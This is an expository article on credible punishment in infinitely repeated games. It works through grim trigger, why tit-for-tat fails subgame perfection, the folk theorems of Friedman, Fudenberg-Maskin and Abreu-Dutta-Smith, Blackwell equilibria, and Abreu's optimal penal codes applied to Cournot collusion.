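# Credible punishment in repeated games and the problem of renegotiation

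## Repeated games and the test of a credible threat

A repeated game models people, firms or states that face the same decision together over and over, and that can base each choice on what the others did before. For example, two shops on one street might set their prices every week, or two governments might review a trade treaty every year. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1950s, largely because repetition can explain cooperation without courts or binding contracts. Each side behaves well today because it fears what the other would do tomorrow. This explanation depends on the threat being credible. If punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, the threat may be empty, and a rival who knows this has little reason to behave. A theory of cooperation through repetition therefore has to identify which punishments are credible and address the possibility that everyone involved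 will prefer to drop a punishment once it falls due.

### The game and its payoffs

The one-period game that the players repeat is the stage game. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs used from here on (player 1's payoff first), it looks like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
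|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating: 3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1. If they play only once, then, both defect and both get 0, although 2 each was available. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this stage game, a Nash equilibrium being a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it, meaning that every player does better under cooperation. (Some authors use the term more loosely, for cases where some gain and nobody loses. Here it always means that everybody gains.)

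The two players now repeat this game forever, and each sees everything that both did in earlier periods. A strategy in the repeated game specifies an action after every possible history, including histories that could never occur if both players followed their strategies. Threats specify what a player will do after such histories. For example, if the threat "If you defect, I will defect" works, the other player never defects and the threat is never carried out.

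The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. It can be below 1 because the players are impatient or because the relationship may end. If the relationship ends after each period with probability θ, and the players do not otherwise mind waiting, next period's payoff arrives only with probability 1 − θ, so δ = 1 − θ. A δ of 0.9 then describes a relationship that lasts ten periods on average, and a δ of 1/3 one that lasts a period and a half. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that the chance of ending has to be constant, or at least never too large, for this to work. If the chance is constant, players who reach period 100 face the same prospects as in period 1, whereas a known final date, however distant, would change the results radically.

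Adding up discounted payoffs gives sums that are hard to read. Getting 2 in every period is worth 2/(1 − δ), which is 3 when δ = 1/3 and 20 when δ = 0.9. Multiplying the sum by (1 − δ) removes the problem, and the result is the average payoff:

average payoff = (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

where u₁ is the payoff in the first period, u₂ in the second, and so on. A steady 2 now has an average payoff of 2 whatever δ is. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, rely repeatedly on a simple consequence of the definition:

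value now = (1 − δ) × today's payoff + δ × average payoff from tomorrow on

Nearly all the arithmetic of credible threats consists of using this line twice, once for obeying and once for disobeying, and comparing the answers.

The feasible payoffs are the payoff pairs that players can reach through a single outcome of the stage game or a mixture of outcomes. On a graph, they fill the four-sided figure with corners (2, 2), (3, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 3). For example, the pair (2.5, 0.5) is feasible because it lies halfway between (2, 2) and (3, −1), and patient players can come close to it by alternating between those two outcomes.

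A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so an opponent punishes most harshly by defecting, and the minmax payoff is 0. In other games the punisher may have to randomise. Rasmusen gives an example in which the target can earn 1 against either of the punisher's two pure actions, but needs a different reply to each. If the punisher chooses between the two actions with equal probability, those replies earn −0.5 on average, so the target does best to choose an action that guarantees 0.

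Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, also call the minmax payoff a player's reservation value, since no equilibrium, repeated or not, can give a player less. A player whose strategy yielded less could switch to the best reply in every period and secure at least the minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this payoff equals what the players get from mutual defection, which is the stage game's equilibrium, and this makes punishment unusually easy in that game.

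### Credibility after every history

Nash equilibrium is a weak test in a repeated game. It requires only that no player could get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the other players' strategies, including their threats, stay fixed. A threat that deters successfully never has to be carried out, so it doesn't reduce the threatening player's payoff, even if carrying it out would be strongly against that player's interest. Subgame perfection, a requirement due to the economist Reinhard Selten, rules out such threats. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every history onward, including histories that should never occur. The play that an equilibrium prescribes from some history onward is a continuation equilibrium, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium contains one continuation equilibrium for each history, though many of them may be identical.

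The one-shot deviation principle makes it easier to check whether strategies are subgame perfect. In a repeated game with discounting, strategies are subgame perfect if no player, after any history, can gain by deviating for a single period and then returning to the original strategy. Without this principle, one would have to check infinitely many possible deviations after each of infinitely many histories, including long plans that lose money for ten periods before becoming profitable.

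The London School of Economics lecture notes *Repeated Games* prove that if a player can profit by departing from a strategy, some one-period deviation is also profitable. Suppose a profitable plan departs from the strategy a finite number of times, and consider the last departure. Either it is profitable by itself, or removing it does not lower the player's payoff and leaves a shorter plan that is still profitable. Repeating this step must eventually produce a single profitable departure. If the plan has infinitely many departures, discounting allows us to cut it off at a date so distant that everything afterward is worth less than half the total gain. The remaining plan has finitely many departures and is still profitable, so the same argument applies.

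The proof requires that the distant future matter little, a condition that Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, states formally as "continuity at infinity". The LSE notes use a contrived game to show what goes wrong without it. One player chooses *a* or *b* in every period of an infinite game, and receives 1 for choosing *a* infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* earns 0 when the player could earn 1, yet switching to *a* in any single period does not raise the payoff.

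### Grim trigger

The simplest way to sustain cooperation is grim trigger. Each player cooperates in the first period and continues to cooperate as long as nobody has defected. Once either player defects, both defect forever. The test therefore has to cover only two kinds of history, those with no defection and those with at least one.

Once somebody has defected, the strategies prescribe defection for ever, which gives each player 0. A player who instead cooperates for one period gets −1 today and 0 from then on, an average payoff of −(1 − δ), which is worse. So no player gains by deviating alone from the punishment, whatever the discount factor. The same holds whenever players repeat an equilibrium of the stage game regardless of history, as Modica (2025) explains in *Notes for Repeated Games*, because nothing a player does today alters the others' future play. Each player's best action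 today is therefore the best reply to what the others are doing today.

Suppose instead that nobody has defected. Cooperating is worth 2. Defecting brings 3 today and 0 in every later period, an average payoff of 3(1 − δ) + δ × 0. Cooperation holds when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

Modica's notes give the general rule. If a deviation gains γ once and loses ε in every later period, it is unprofitable when δ ≥ γ/(γ + ε). In the running game the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so the threshold is 1/3. The LSE notes use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of 0 (and the lone cooperator gets 0). The gain is still 1, but the loss falls to 1, so the threshold rises to 1/2. A milder punishment requires more patient players. In the running game, no harsher threat can lower the threshold below 1/3, because grim trigger already holds the offender to the minmax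 payoff of 0.

Unequal bargains require more patience than equal ones because the player who gets less from the deal has less to lose if it collapses. Modica works through an arrangement in which the players alternate between mutual cooperation and a period in which only player 1 defects, with permanent defection as the penalty for breaking it. Modica's payoffs are double those of the running game, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. At the start of each cycle, player 2 can expect (2 − δ)/(1 + δ) by complying and 3(1 − δ) by defecting at once, so compliance requires a δ of at least about 0.77.

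For grim trigger to be a credible threat, players must respond to their own defections as well as the other player's. The LSE notes distinguish a version in which each player reacts only to the *other's* defections. Suppose a player has just defected against a cooperator. This version requires the offender to cooperate next period, since the other player's record is clean, but the other player is about to defect. Cooperating would earn the offender −1 that period and defecting would earn 0, with mutual defection following in either case. This version therefore fails the one-period test at every discount factor.

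### Why tit-for-tat fails

Tit-for-tat looks more reasonable than grim trigger because it is more forgiving. A player cooperates in the first period and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy became famous through its success in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. However, it has a problem as a credible threat.

When both players use tit-for-tat, a single defection makes them alternate endlessly, with the defector getting 3, then −1 when the other retaliates, then 3 again, and so on. The average payoff of this stream is (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) if it starts with 3 and (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ) if it starts with −1. Tit-for-tat depends only on the last period's actions, so there are four cases to check.

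| Last period | Tit-for-tat now prescribes | Value of following it | Value of departing once | Following it pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 2 | (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Only the other defected | Defect | (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) | 2 | δ ≤ 1/3 |
| Only this player defected | Cooperate | (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ) | 0 | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Both defected | Defect | 0 | (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/3 |

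The problem is in the second row. A player who has just suffered a defection should retaliate, but retaliating starts the alternation. Letting the defection pass restores cooperation immediately, because the offender is about to copy the other player's cooperation from last period. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth about 1.1 and letting the defection pass is worth 2. Patience makes players unwilling to defect first, but it also makes them unwilling to punish. Both requirements hold only at exactly δ = 1/3.

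Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the general condition. When payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only if a lone defector gets exactly 1/(1 − δ) and a lone cooperator exactly −δ/(1 − δ). Halving the payoffs of the running game turns 3 into 3/2 and −1 into −1/2, and both equations give δ = 1/3. They call this equilibrium "accidental", which seems fair because any change in δ destroys it. At δ = 1/3, a player facing tit-for-tat is indifferent among all sequences of actions.

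A player 2 who uses tit-for-tat ignores their own past actions, so they behave the same way after a period of mutual cooperation as after one in which player 1 cooperated and player 2 defected. Player 1 must therefore be able to do equally well in both cases. But tit-for-tat has player 1 cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, and these responses are equally good only by coincidence. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result. If either player's strategy responds only to the other's past actions, and the pair of strategies stays subgame perfect over any range of that other player's discount factors, then both players defect in every period. This result also applies to the version of grim trigger that ignores a player's own defections.

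### What the test leaves out

For any δ above 1/3, two players using tit-for-tat are in Nash equilibrium because neither gains by defecting first if the other would retaliate. Subgame perfection also requires that retaliating be a best response once someone has defected. Farrell and Maskin call a threat credible if, when the time came to carry it out, "no single player would unilaterally wish to back out". Grim trigger passes this test because, after a defection, each player expects the other to keep defecting, and the best response to that is to defect as well. A player who believes the other will follow the strategy therefore has reason enough to punish, even without anger or a sense of duty.

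Under subgame perfection, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, history can determine which of several continuation equilibria the players play, but it cannot induce a player to act against their own interest. Grim trigger has two continuation equilibria: cooperation forever, worth 2 to each player, and defection forever, worth 0 to each. A single defection moves both players, including the innocent one, from the better equilibrium to the worse. Neither can escape alone, since a player who cooperates against a defector loses 1. Together they could return immediately to cooperation and each gain 2, but the conditions for subgame perfection cover only deviations by one player at a time, so they do not address whether the players would do this.

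## The folk theorem and why punishers must be rewarded

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest punishment is also an equilibrium of the stage game, so each player is willing to carry it out. In many other games, holding an offender to the minmax payoff can lower the punishers' own payoffs in every period, and subgame perfection requires that they be willing to accept this loss. The main theorems on repeated games differ in what gives punishers a reason to accept it.

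### Minmaxing the offender for ever

The folk theorem describes which average payoffs patient players can sustain. It got its name because game theorists believed it before anyone had proved it, as Ozdaglar (2010) explains in *Lecture 15*. In the Nash form of the theorem, if the game goes on forever and δ is close enough to 1, some Nash equilibrium yields any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than their minmax payoff. If the combination lies between outcomes of the stage game, the players can achieve it by following a public random draw, such as a coin toss that everyone sees.

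The proof uses a version of grim trigger. Everyone plays the actions that produce the target payoffs, and if one player deviates, the others minmax that player for ever. Let v be a player's target payoff, b the highest payoff that player can get in any single period, and m the minmax payoff. Deviating is then worth at most (1 − δ)b + δm, so nobody gains from it when

δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m)

for every player. In the running prisoner's dilemma this gives (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, the same threshold as before. The target has to be strictly above the minmax payoff. Forges, Mertens and Neyman (1986), in *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting*, showed that the theorem can break down if it also includes payoffs exactly at the minmax level.

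Ozdaglar uses the following game to show what is wrong with these threats.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 6, 6 | 0, −100 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 7, 1 | 0, −100 |

Suppose the players want to sustain 6 each. Player 2 has no reason to deviate, but player 1 could get 7 by switching to D. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by playing R, so the formula gives a threshold of only 1/7. This works as a Nash equilibrium because the threat deters player 1, so player 2 never has to play R.

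But if player 1 deviated, player 2 would have to accept −100 in every period from then on. Playing L instead would bring at least 1 and would not make player 1's later behaviour any worse, since player 1 is already supposed to punish or ignore player 2 for ever. Player 2 would therefore abandon the punishment immediately, whatever the discount factor.

### Friedman's theorem

The economist James Friedman found a simple way round this problem in 1971. Players can punish a deviation by switching permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, a punishment known as Nash reversion. As with grim trigger, nobody then needs a further reason to punish. Under Friedman's theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain in subgame-perfect equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman was concerned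 only with Nash equilibrium, although his strategies are also subgame perfect.

The theorem covers fewer payoffs because the threat is milder. In Ozdaglar's game, the only stage-game equilibrium is D and L, which gives player 1 a payoff of 7, so returning to it would reward player 1 for deviating from an agreement worth 6. The theorem also cannot support payoffs below those of the stage game's only equilibrium, though repetition can. In a three-action game that Ozdaglar gives, the unique equilibrium is worth 2 to each player, but players with δ ≥ 1/2 can keep getting 1 each for ever, because anyone who tries to do better triggers a period with a payoff of −1.

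Many applications use the narrower result because its strategies are simpler. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) aims to extend the folk theorem to players who observe each other imperfectly. It uses only Nash reversion, since minmax punishments would require separate incentives for the punishers.

### Two players who minmax each other

Another natural repair is to punish anyone who refuses to punish, then anyone who refuses to carry out that second punishment, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed in the 1970s that this works when players do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin explain why it can fail when players do discount it.

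In their example, each of two players chooses A or B. Both get 1 if they both choose A, and both get −1 if they both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets −2 and the other gets 0. Each player can therefore hold the other to 0 by choosing B, but gets −2 if the other responds with A. Suppose the players use a public random draw to coordinate, so that both choose A 55% of the time and both choose B 45% of the time. Each then gets an average of 0.1, which is low but above the minmax payoff of 0, so the folk theorem should cover this agreement.

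A player who chooses A when the draw calls for B gains 1 immediately. If the offender loses 0.1 per period while being punished, the punishment must last about 10 periods to wipe out this gain. The punisher gets −2 in each of those periods, so the threat that makes the punisher comply must last more than 200 periods. Enforcing that threat would take another of more than 4,000 periods. Players who do not discount can keep lengthening the punishments in this way, but discounting limits how severe even an endless punishment can be. At δ = 0.99, a player punished for ever loses about 10 in total, whereas the punisher loses about 20 by carrying out the first punishment and so would rather be punished for ever than carry it out.

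With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this sequence of ever longer punishments by having both players minmax each other at the same time. Their strategies work as follows:

1. Both players play the agreed actions as long as neither has deviated.
2. After any deviation, both minmax each other for T periods and then return to the agreement.
3. If anyone deviates during those T periods, the count starts again from the beginning.

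During the punishment, each player faces the other's minmax action, so deviating can bring at most the minmax payoff today. It also delays the return to cooperation. Both players therefore go through with the punishment if its value from the first period onward, including the later return to cooperation, exceeds the minmax payoff. If p is this value and w is what a player gets in each period of mutual minmaxing, then

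p = (1 − δᵀ)w + δᵀv.

The number of periods T must be large enough to deter the original deviation, so that (1 − δ)b + δp is less than v, but small enough to keep p above m. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that such a T exists whenever δ is close enough to 1. With two players, subgame-perfect equilibria can therefore sustain every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax payoffs without further conditions.

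In Ozdaglar's game, a single period of punishment is enough. Player 1 plays D and player 2 plays R, giving them 0 and −100, and then they return to 6 each. This deters player 1 whenever δ ≥ 1/6. Player 2 will carry out the punishment only if the payoff from doing so, −100(1 − δ) + 6δ, is at least the minmax payoff of 1, which requires δ ≥ 101/106, or about 0.953. Refusing would give player 2 a payoff of 1 today, but the same −100 would still have to come before cooperation could resume. Making the threat credible with these strategies therefore takes much more patience than the δ ≥ 1/7 that was enough for a Nash equilibrium.

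The same method also sustains the agreement worth 0.1, for which the escalating punishments failed even at a δ of 0.99. The punishment is one period in which both players choose B, and it restarts if either refuses. This works for any δ of at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

### Paying the punishers afterwards

Mutual minmaxing may be impossible with three or more players, because player 2 may need one action to help minmax player 1 and a different one to help minmax player 3. The group then has to punish one offender at a time, and the punishers are no longer minmaxed themselves while they do it.

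Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to reward the punishers afterwards. If player j deviates, the others minmax j for long enough to remove the gain from deviating. Play then moves permanently to new payoffs in which j gets somewhat less than under the original agreement, and every other player gets slightly more than they would have received as the offender. If another player k deviates during or after the punishment, the process starts again with k as the offender.

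The bonus only has to make punishing better than becoming the next offender; it need not leave the punishers better off than they were before the deviation. A small bonus can outweigh a large loss from punishing because the loss lasts for a fixed number of periods and the bonus lasts forever. A bonus of 0.1 per period, starting next period, is worth 0.9 today at δ = 0.9, 9.9 at δ = 0.99 and 99.9 at δ = 0.999. Sufficiently patient players will therefore carry out the punishment to get the bonus, however large the loss.

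Rewarding punishers requires payoffs that can vary player by player. If every arrangement that gave the punishers a bonus also gave one to the offender, the reward would undo the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assume full dimensionality, meaning that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the feasible payoffs must fill a solid region instead of lying on a flat surface or a line. From any point inside that region, one player's payoff can go up or down slightly while the other two stay the same.

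Patient players need no bonus to punish in some of the games that Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) consider in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*. If minmaxing another player still leaves the punisher with more than their own minmax payoff, and the punishments use no randomisation, the threat of becoming the next target is enough. When punishing leaves a player worse off than being punished, a bonus can still work, and under somewhat stronger conditions it can hold the offender to exactly the minmax payoff. Every Nash equilibrium payoff can then also be reached in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even at discount factors below 1, although some Nash equilibrium strategies are not subgame perfect.

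### When all three players have the same payoffs

Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper also shows by example why the folk theorem needs some condition of this kind. Three players each choose left or right. Everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, because the other two can hold that player to 0 by choosing different actions. According to the Nash folk theorem, patient players can therefore sustain a low average payoff such as 0.1, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are.

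The argument starts with a single period, in which each of the three players chooses left with some probability (possibly 0 or 1). At least two of these probabilities must be at least 1/2, or at least two must be at most 1/2. In the first case, the third player can choose left and get an expected payoff of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the second, the third player can get the same by choosing right. So whatever the players plan to do, at least one of them can get at least 1/4 in the current period.

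Now let a be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium (strictly, the limit that such payoffs approach). In an equilibrium worth a, the player who can get 1/4 today could do so and then receive at least a from tomorrow on, since the punishment must itself be an equilibrium. Deviating must not pay, so

a ≥ (1 − δ) × 1/4 + δa,

which simplifies to a ≥ 1/4. The discount factor disappears from the answer, so more patience does not help. The bound is also exact, because if all three players choose left and right with equal probability, they are in a stage-game equilibrium worth 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

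All three players always receive the same payoff, so the group cannot reward two of them for punishing the third. The folk theorem therefore fails in this game for every δ below 1, even though Aumann and Shapley's result holds for it without discounting.

### Only pairs of players have to differ

The folk theorem holds under a weaker condition than full dimensionality. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, require only that no two players have equivalent utilities. Two players have equivalent utilities if one player's payoff always equals c + d times the other's, for some constants c and d, with d positive. Such players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same order.

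Pairs are sufficient because an equilibrium only has to deter one deviator at a time. If player 1 has deviated and player 2 is deciding whether to help punish, player 2 compares what follows player 1's deviation with what would follow their own. The players therefore need one set of later payoffs for each possible deviator, with each player doing worse after their own deviation than after anyone else's. Abreu and colleagues prove that such payoffs exist whenever no two players have equivalent utilities, leaving aside players who are indifferent among all outcomes.

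Suppose, for example, that three players always divide a total of 6, and that their actions determine the shares. The feasible payoffs lie in a plane, so full dimensionality fails. But no two players have equivalent utilities, since a gain for one can come at the expense of either of the others. If they have agreed on 2 each and one of them commits an offence, they can take 0.2 from the offender's share and split it equally between the other two, leaving the offender with 1.8 and each punisher with 2.1.

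The condition is also close to necessary. Abreu and colleagues show that the folk theorem requires it in any game where no combination of actions can simultaneously hold two players to the lowest payoffs each could get without anyone falling below minmax. Two-player games don't need the condition because both players can minmax each other simultaneously. The folk theorem therefore holds even for two players with identical payoffs, but it can fail for three.

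The economist Quan Wen worked out how severely players can be punished in games where some of them do have equivalent utilities. The limit is the *effective minmax payoff*, which is the lowest payoff that results when, for each combination of actions, whichever member of a group with equivalent utilities can improve the outcome most does so. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain that a player will refuse to do anything too harmful to someone with equivalent utilities, since it would harm them just as much. In the three-player example, the effective minmax payoff is 1/4 when players can randomise. Wen proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above this limit, so the general theorem still holds with a less severe punishment.

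### Punishments that involve randomising

Punishment is also harder to enforce when minmaxing requires the punisher to choose at random. Suppose player 2 must choose X and Y with equal probability to hold player 1 to the minmax payoff, but X gives player 2 a higher payoff today. Player 2 would then prefer to choose X every time. The other players can see which action player 2 chose, but not whether a coin toss selected it. They could detect and punish any action other than X or Y, but a choice of X is always consistent with following the rule.

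Player 2 will randomise as required only if X and Y are equally good over the whole game. Fudenberg and Maskin achieve this by making the later bonus depend on the actions the punisher chose. If X yields 1 more today, a punisher who chose X gets a later bonus that is smaller by just enough to cancel the advantage. Abreu and colleagues do the same by adjusting the probability of moving to continuation payoffs that are better for the punisher. With these adjustments, the folk theorem holds even when players see only each other's actions.

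The adjustment has to match the discount factor exactly. If X yields 1 more today, the bonus after Y must be larger by (1 − δ)/δ in every later period. That is about 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.05 at δ = 0.95. If the players set the difference at 0.11 but the true discount factor is 0.95, the punisher strictly prefers Y and will not randomise.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria remain if players do not know the discount factor this precisely. They call a set of strategies a Blackwell equilibrium if it is an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. The name comes from David Blackwell, who introduced the corresponding idea for decisions by a single person. In the running prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger passes this test, but tit-for-tat fails because it is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/3. More generally,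 all of Friedman's equilibria pass, because players who repeat a stage-game equilibrium need no later compensation.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove that in a subgame-perfect Blackwell equilibrium, players can randomise only between actions that give them the same payoff *today*. To see why, write the difference between choosing X and choosing Y as

d₀ + δd₁ + δ²d₂ + …

where d₀ is the difference in today's payoff, d₁ the difference in tomorrow's, and so on. A player who randomises must be indifferent, so this sum must equal zero. At one particular δ, later differences can cancel today's. For the sum to be zero at every δ in some range, however, each term must be zero separately, including d₀. No scheme of later rewards can therefore make up for a difference today across the whole range.

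This rules out some of the harshest punishments. In an example from the paper, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by choosing L and R with equal probability. But R always pays player 2 more than L, so player 2 cannot be indifferent between them today. The harshest mixture that satisfies the new requirement has player 2 choose L three quarters of the time and a third action, M, the rest of the time. This holds player 1 to 3/4, and no Blackwell equilibrium can give player 1 less. Without randomising, player 2 could hold player 1 only to 1, which is also what player 1 gets under Nash reversion.

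Cavounidis and colleagues recover a folk theorem by replacing the ordinary minmax payoff with this higher minimum, provided the payoffs above the new minimum satisfy full dimensionality. In this version, the condition matters even with two players.

The restriction has much stronger effects when players cannot observe each other's actions directly. Suppose they see only a shared, noisy signal, such as a market price, and have no public random draw to coordinate on. In almost all such games, if players condition only on the shared signals, they can randomise in a Blackwell equilibrium only when they are playing a stage-game equilibrium. If each player instead receives a private signal, and these signals are independent given the actions, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is that both players defect in every period.

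## Nash reversion and Abreu's optimal penal codes

The folk theorem applies to players whose δ is close enough to 1. For firms or governments with a given δ, how much cooperation they can sustain depends on how much a deviator stands to lose. Nash reversion, the punishment in Friedman's theorem, is always credible but often mild. In the 1980s, Dilip Abreu worked out how harsh a credible punishment can be when players are not extremely patient.

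### One punishment path for each player

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, describes strategies in terms of paths, which are infinite lists of what every player does in each period. A strategy can prescribe a different punishment path after every possible deviation, including deviations from other punishments. A *simple strategy profile* has one cooperative path and one punishment path for each player, so it has only n + 1 paths for n players. Play begins on the cooperative path. Whenever a player deviates from the current path, everyone starts that player's punishment path from its first period. A player who deviates during their own punishment therefore restarts it, and a player who refuses to punish someone else is punished next. If two or more players deviate at once, play continues as if nobody had deviated.

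Abreu proves that simple strategy profiles can produce every path of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that nobody randomises. Suppose such an equilibrium deters player 1 from deviating in period 5 by threatening some continuation equilibrium. We can replace that threat with the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for player 1. The new threat is at least as harsh, so it still deters, and behaviour on the path stays the same because nobody has to carry the threat out. The same replacement works for every player and every period. It also works within the punishments, since the threat of each player's worst equilibrium can deter departures from the punishment paths too. The n punishment paths therefore support the cooperative path and one another, and together they form an optimal penal code.

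To find out whether players can sustain a path, it is then enough to check one condition for every player in every period. The LSE notes give it in this form:

value of staying on the path ≥ (1 − δ) × best payoff today + δ × worst equilibrium payoff

The last term is the same for small and large offences, so the punishment need not be proportional to the offence. A threat far harsher than a small offence requires does no harm if the offence never happens. If players sometimes deviated by mistake, they would have to undergo these punishments, and proportion would matter. In games without discounting, however, punishments may have to grow with the gain they are meant to deter, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's example of escalating punishments.

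The condition also limits how harsh a punishment can be. Let w be the value of a player's punishment and d the most the player could get in the punishment's first period by resisting. Since resisting restarts the punishment, the player complies if w ≥ (1 − δ)d + δw, which simplifies to w ≥ d. A harsh punishment must therefore start with the other players choosing actions against which even the best reply earns little.

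All this requires a worst equilibrium to exist for each player. Equilibria could give player 1 payoffs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with none giving 0. The LSE notes show that this can't happen when the action sets are finite (or closed and bounded, with payoffs that vary continuously) and the stage game has a pure-strategy equilibrium. The proof takes the set of equilibrium payoffs and adds any limits that those payoffs approach. Every payoff in the enlarged set still combines an action today with payoffs from the same set tomorrow, and the threats that enforce the action also come from that set. The incentive conditions still hold because they require only that obeying be at least as good as deviating, which remains true in the limit. We can therefore build a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any payoff in the set by finding today's action and tomorrow's payoffs, then repeating this for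 each later period. This means that the added limits, including the lowest one, are also equilibrium payoffs.

### The stick and the carrot

Abreu (1986), in *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames*, derived the harshest punishment for identical firms that choose how much to produce, when all of them produce the same amount during the punishment. In the first period, the stick, every firm produces so much that the price collapses. The firms then return to low output and high profits for ever, the carrot. If any firm departs from either phase, the punishment starts again in the next period.

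Two conditions make this an equilibrium. Lambertini and Sasaki (1998), in *Optimal Punishments in Linear Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation*, express them as follows:

gain from cheating on the carrot ≤ δ × (carrot profit − stick profit)

gain from cheating on the stick ≤ δ × (carrot profit − stick profit)

The right-hand sides are the same because after either offence the firms get a stick next period instead of a carrot. A harsher stick increases this loss and so makes cheating on the carrot less attractive. But it usually also increases what a firm can save by staying out of the stick, which limits how harsh the stick can be.

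Firms will accept a larger loss today if they expect higher profits tomorrow, so a better carrot makes a harsher stick credible. The optimal punishment therefore ends with the most profitable output that the punishment itself can sustain. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) lists this among the solution's main properties, along with the fact that the punishment is always harsher than Nash reversion in these markets. The same pair of conditions thus determines both the harshest symmetric punishment and the most collusion it can support. Farrell and Maskin doubt that players who can renegotiate would carry out such a punishment, because the stick hurts every firm, including those that did nothing wrong.

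### Two firms choosing quantities

Suppose that two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output, and that the price never falls below zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on cartels, gives general formulas for this market. The firms' combined profit is highest when each produces 1/4. The price is then 1/2 and each earns 1/8. If one firm produces 1/4, the other does best by producing 3/8 and earns 9/64. In the usual one-shot equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

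If the firms punish cheating by returning to this equilibrium for ever, collusion holds when

1/8 ≥ (1 − δ) × 9/64 + δ × 1/9, that is, when δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

Now suppose that they punish by each producing 1 for a single period and then returning to 1/4. One firm's output of 1 is enough to push the price to zero, so the other earns nothing whatever it does and has no reason to resist the stick. Cheating on the carrot gains 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64, so collusion requires

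1/64 ≤ δ × (1/8 − 0), that is, δ ≥ 1/8.

Nash reversion takes only 1/72 from the cheat in every later period, while the stick takes 1/8 in the next period. At δ = 1/8, the permanent loss has a present value of only 1/504. The loss from a single period at a zero price has a present value of 1/64, equal to the cheat's gain.

This example is slightly peculiar because, with no costs, producing 1 each is also an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The firms could revert to *that* equilibrium for ever, which would hold a cheat to the minmax payoff of 0, the harshest punishment possible, and sustain the monopoly output at any δ ≥ 1/9.

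If each unit costs 0.01 to produce, this bad equilibrium disappears, since a firm facing a price of zero would rather produce nothing. A one-period stick can still do equally well. At δ = 1/9, each firm produces about 1.53 in the stick period and loses about 0.015. The return to collusion is worth just enough to offset that loss, so a firm that cheats can again expect exactly 0. Reverting to the ordinary equilibrium still requires a δ of 9/17.

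The number of firms also matters. The formulas in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes give the following minimum discount factors for sustaining the monopoly output, shared equally and with no costs:

| Number of firms | Nash reversion (usual equilibrium) | One period at a zero price | Cheat held to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.75 | Impossible | 0.67 |

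With ten firms, each one's share of the monopoly profit is 0.025, but a firm gains about 0.051 by cheating, so losing one period's share can never deter it. The firms need a longer price war, or one in which they lose money. The MIT notes show that if the punishment leaves a firm with exactly 0, it makes no difference whether the losses come in one period or several.

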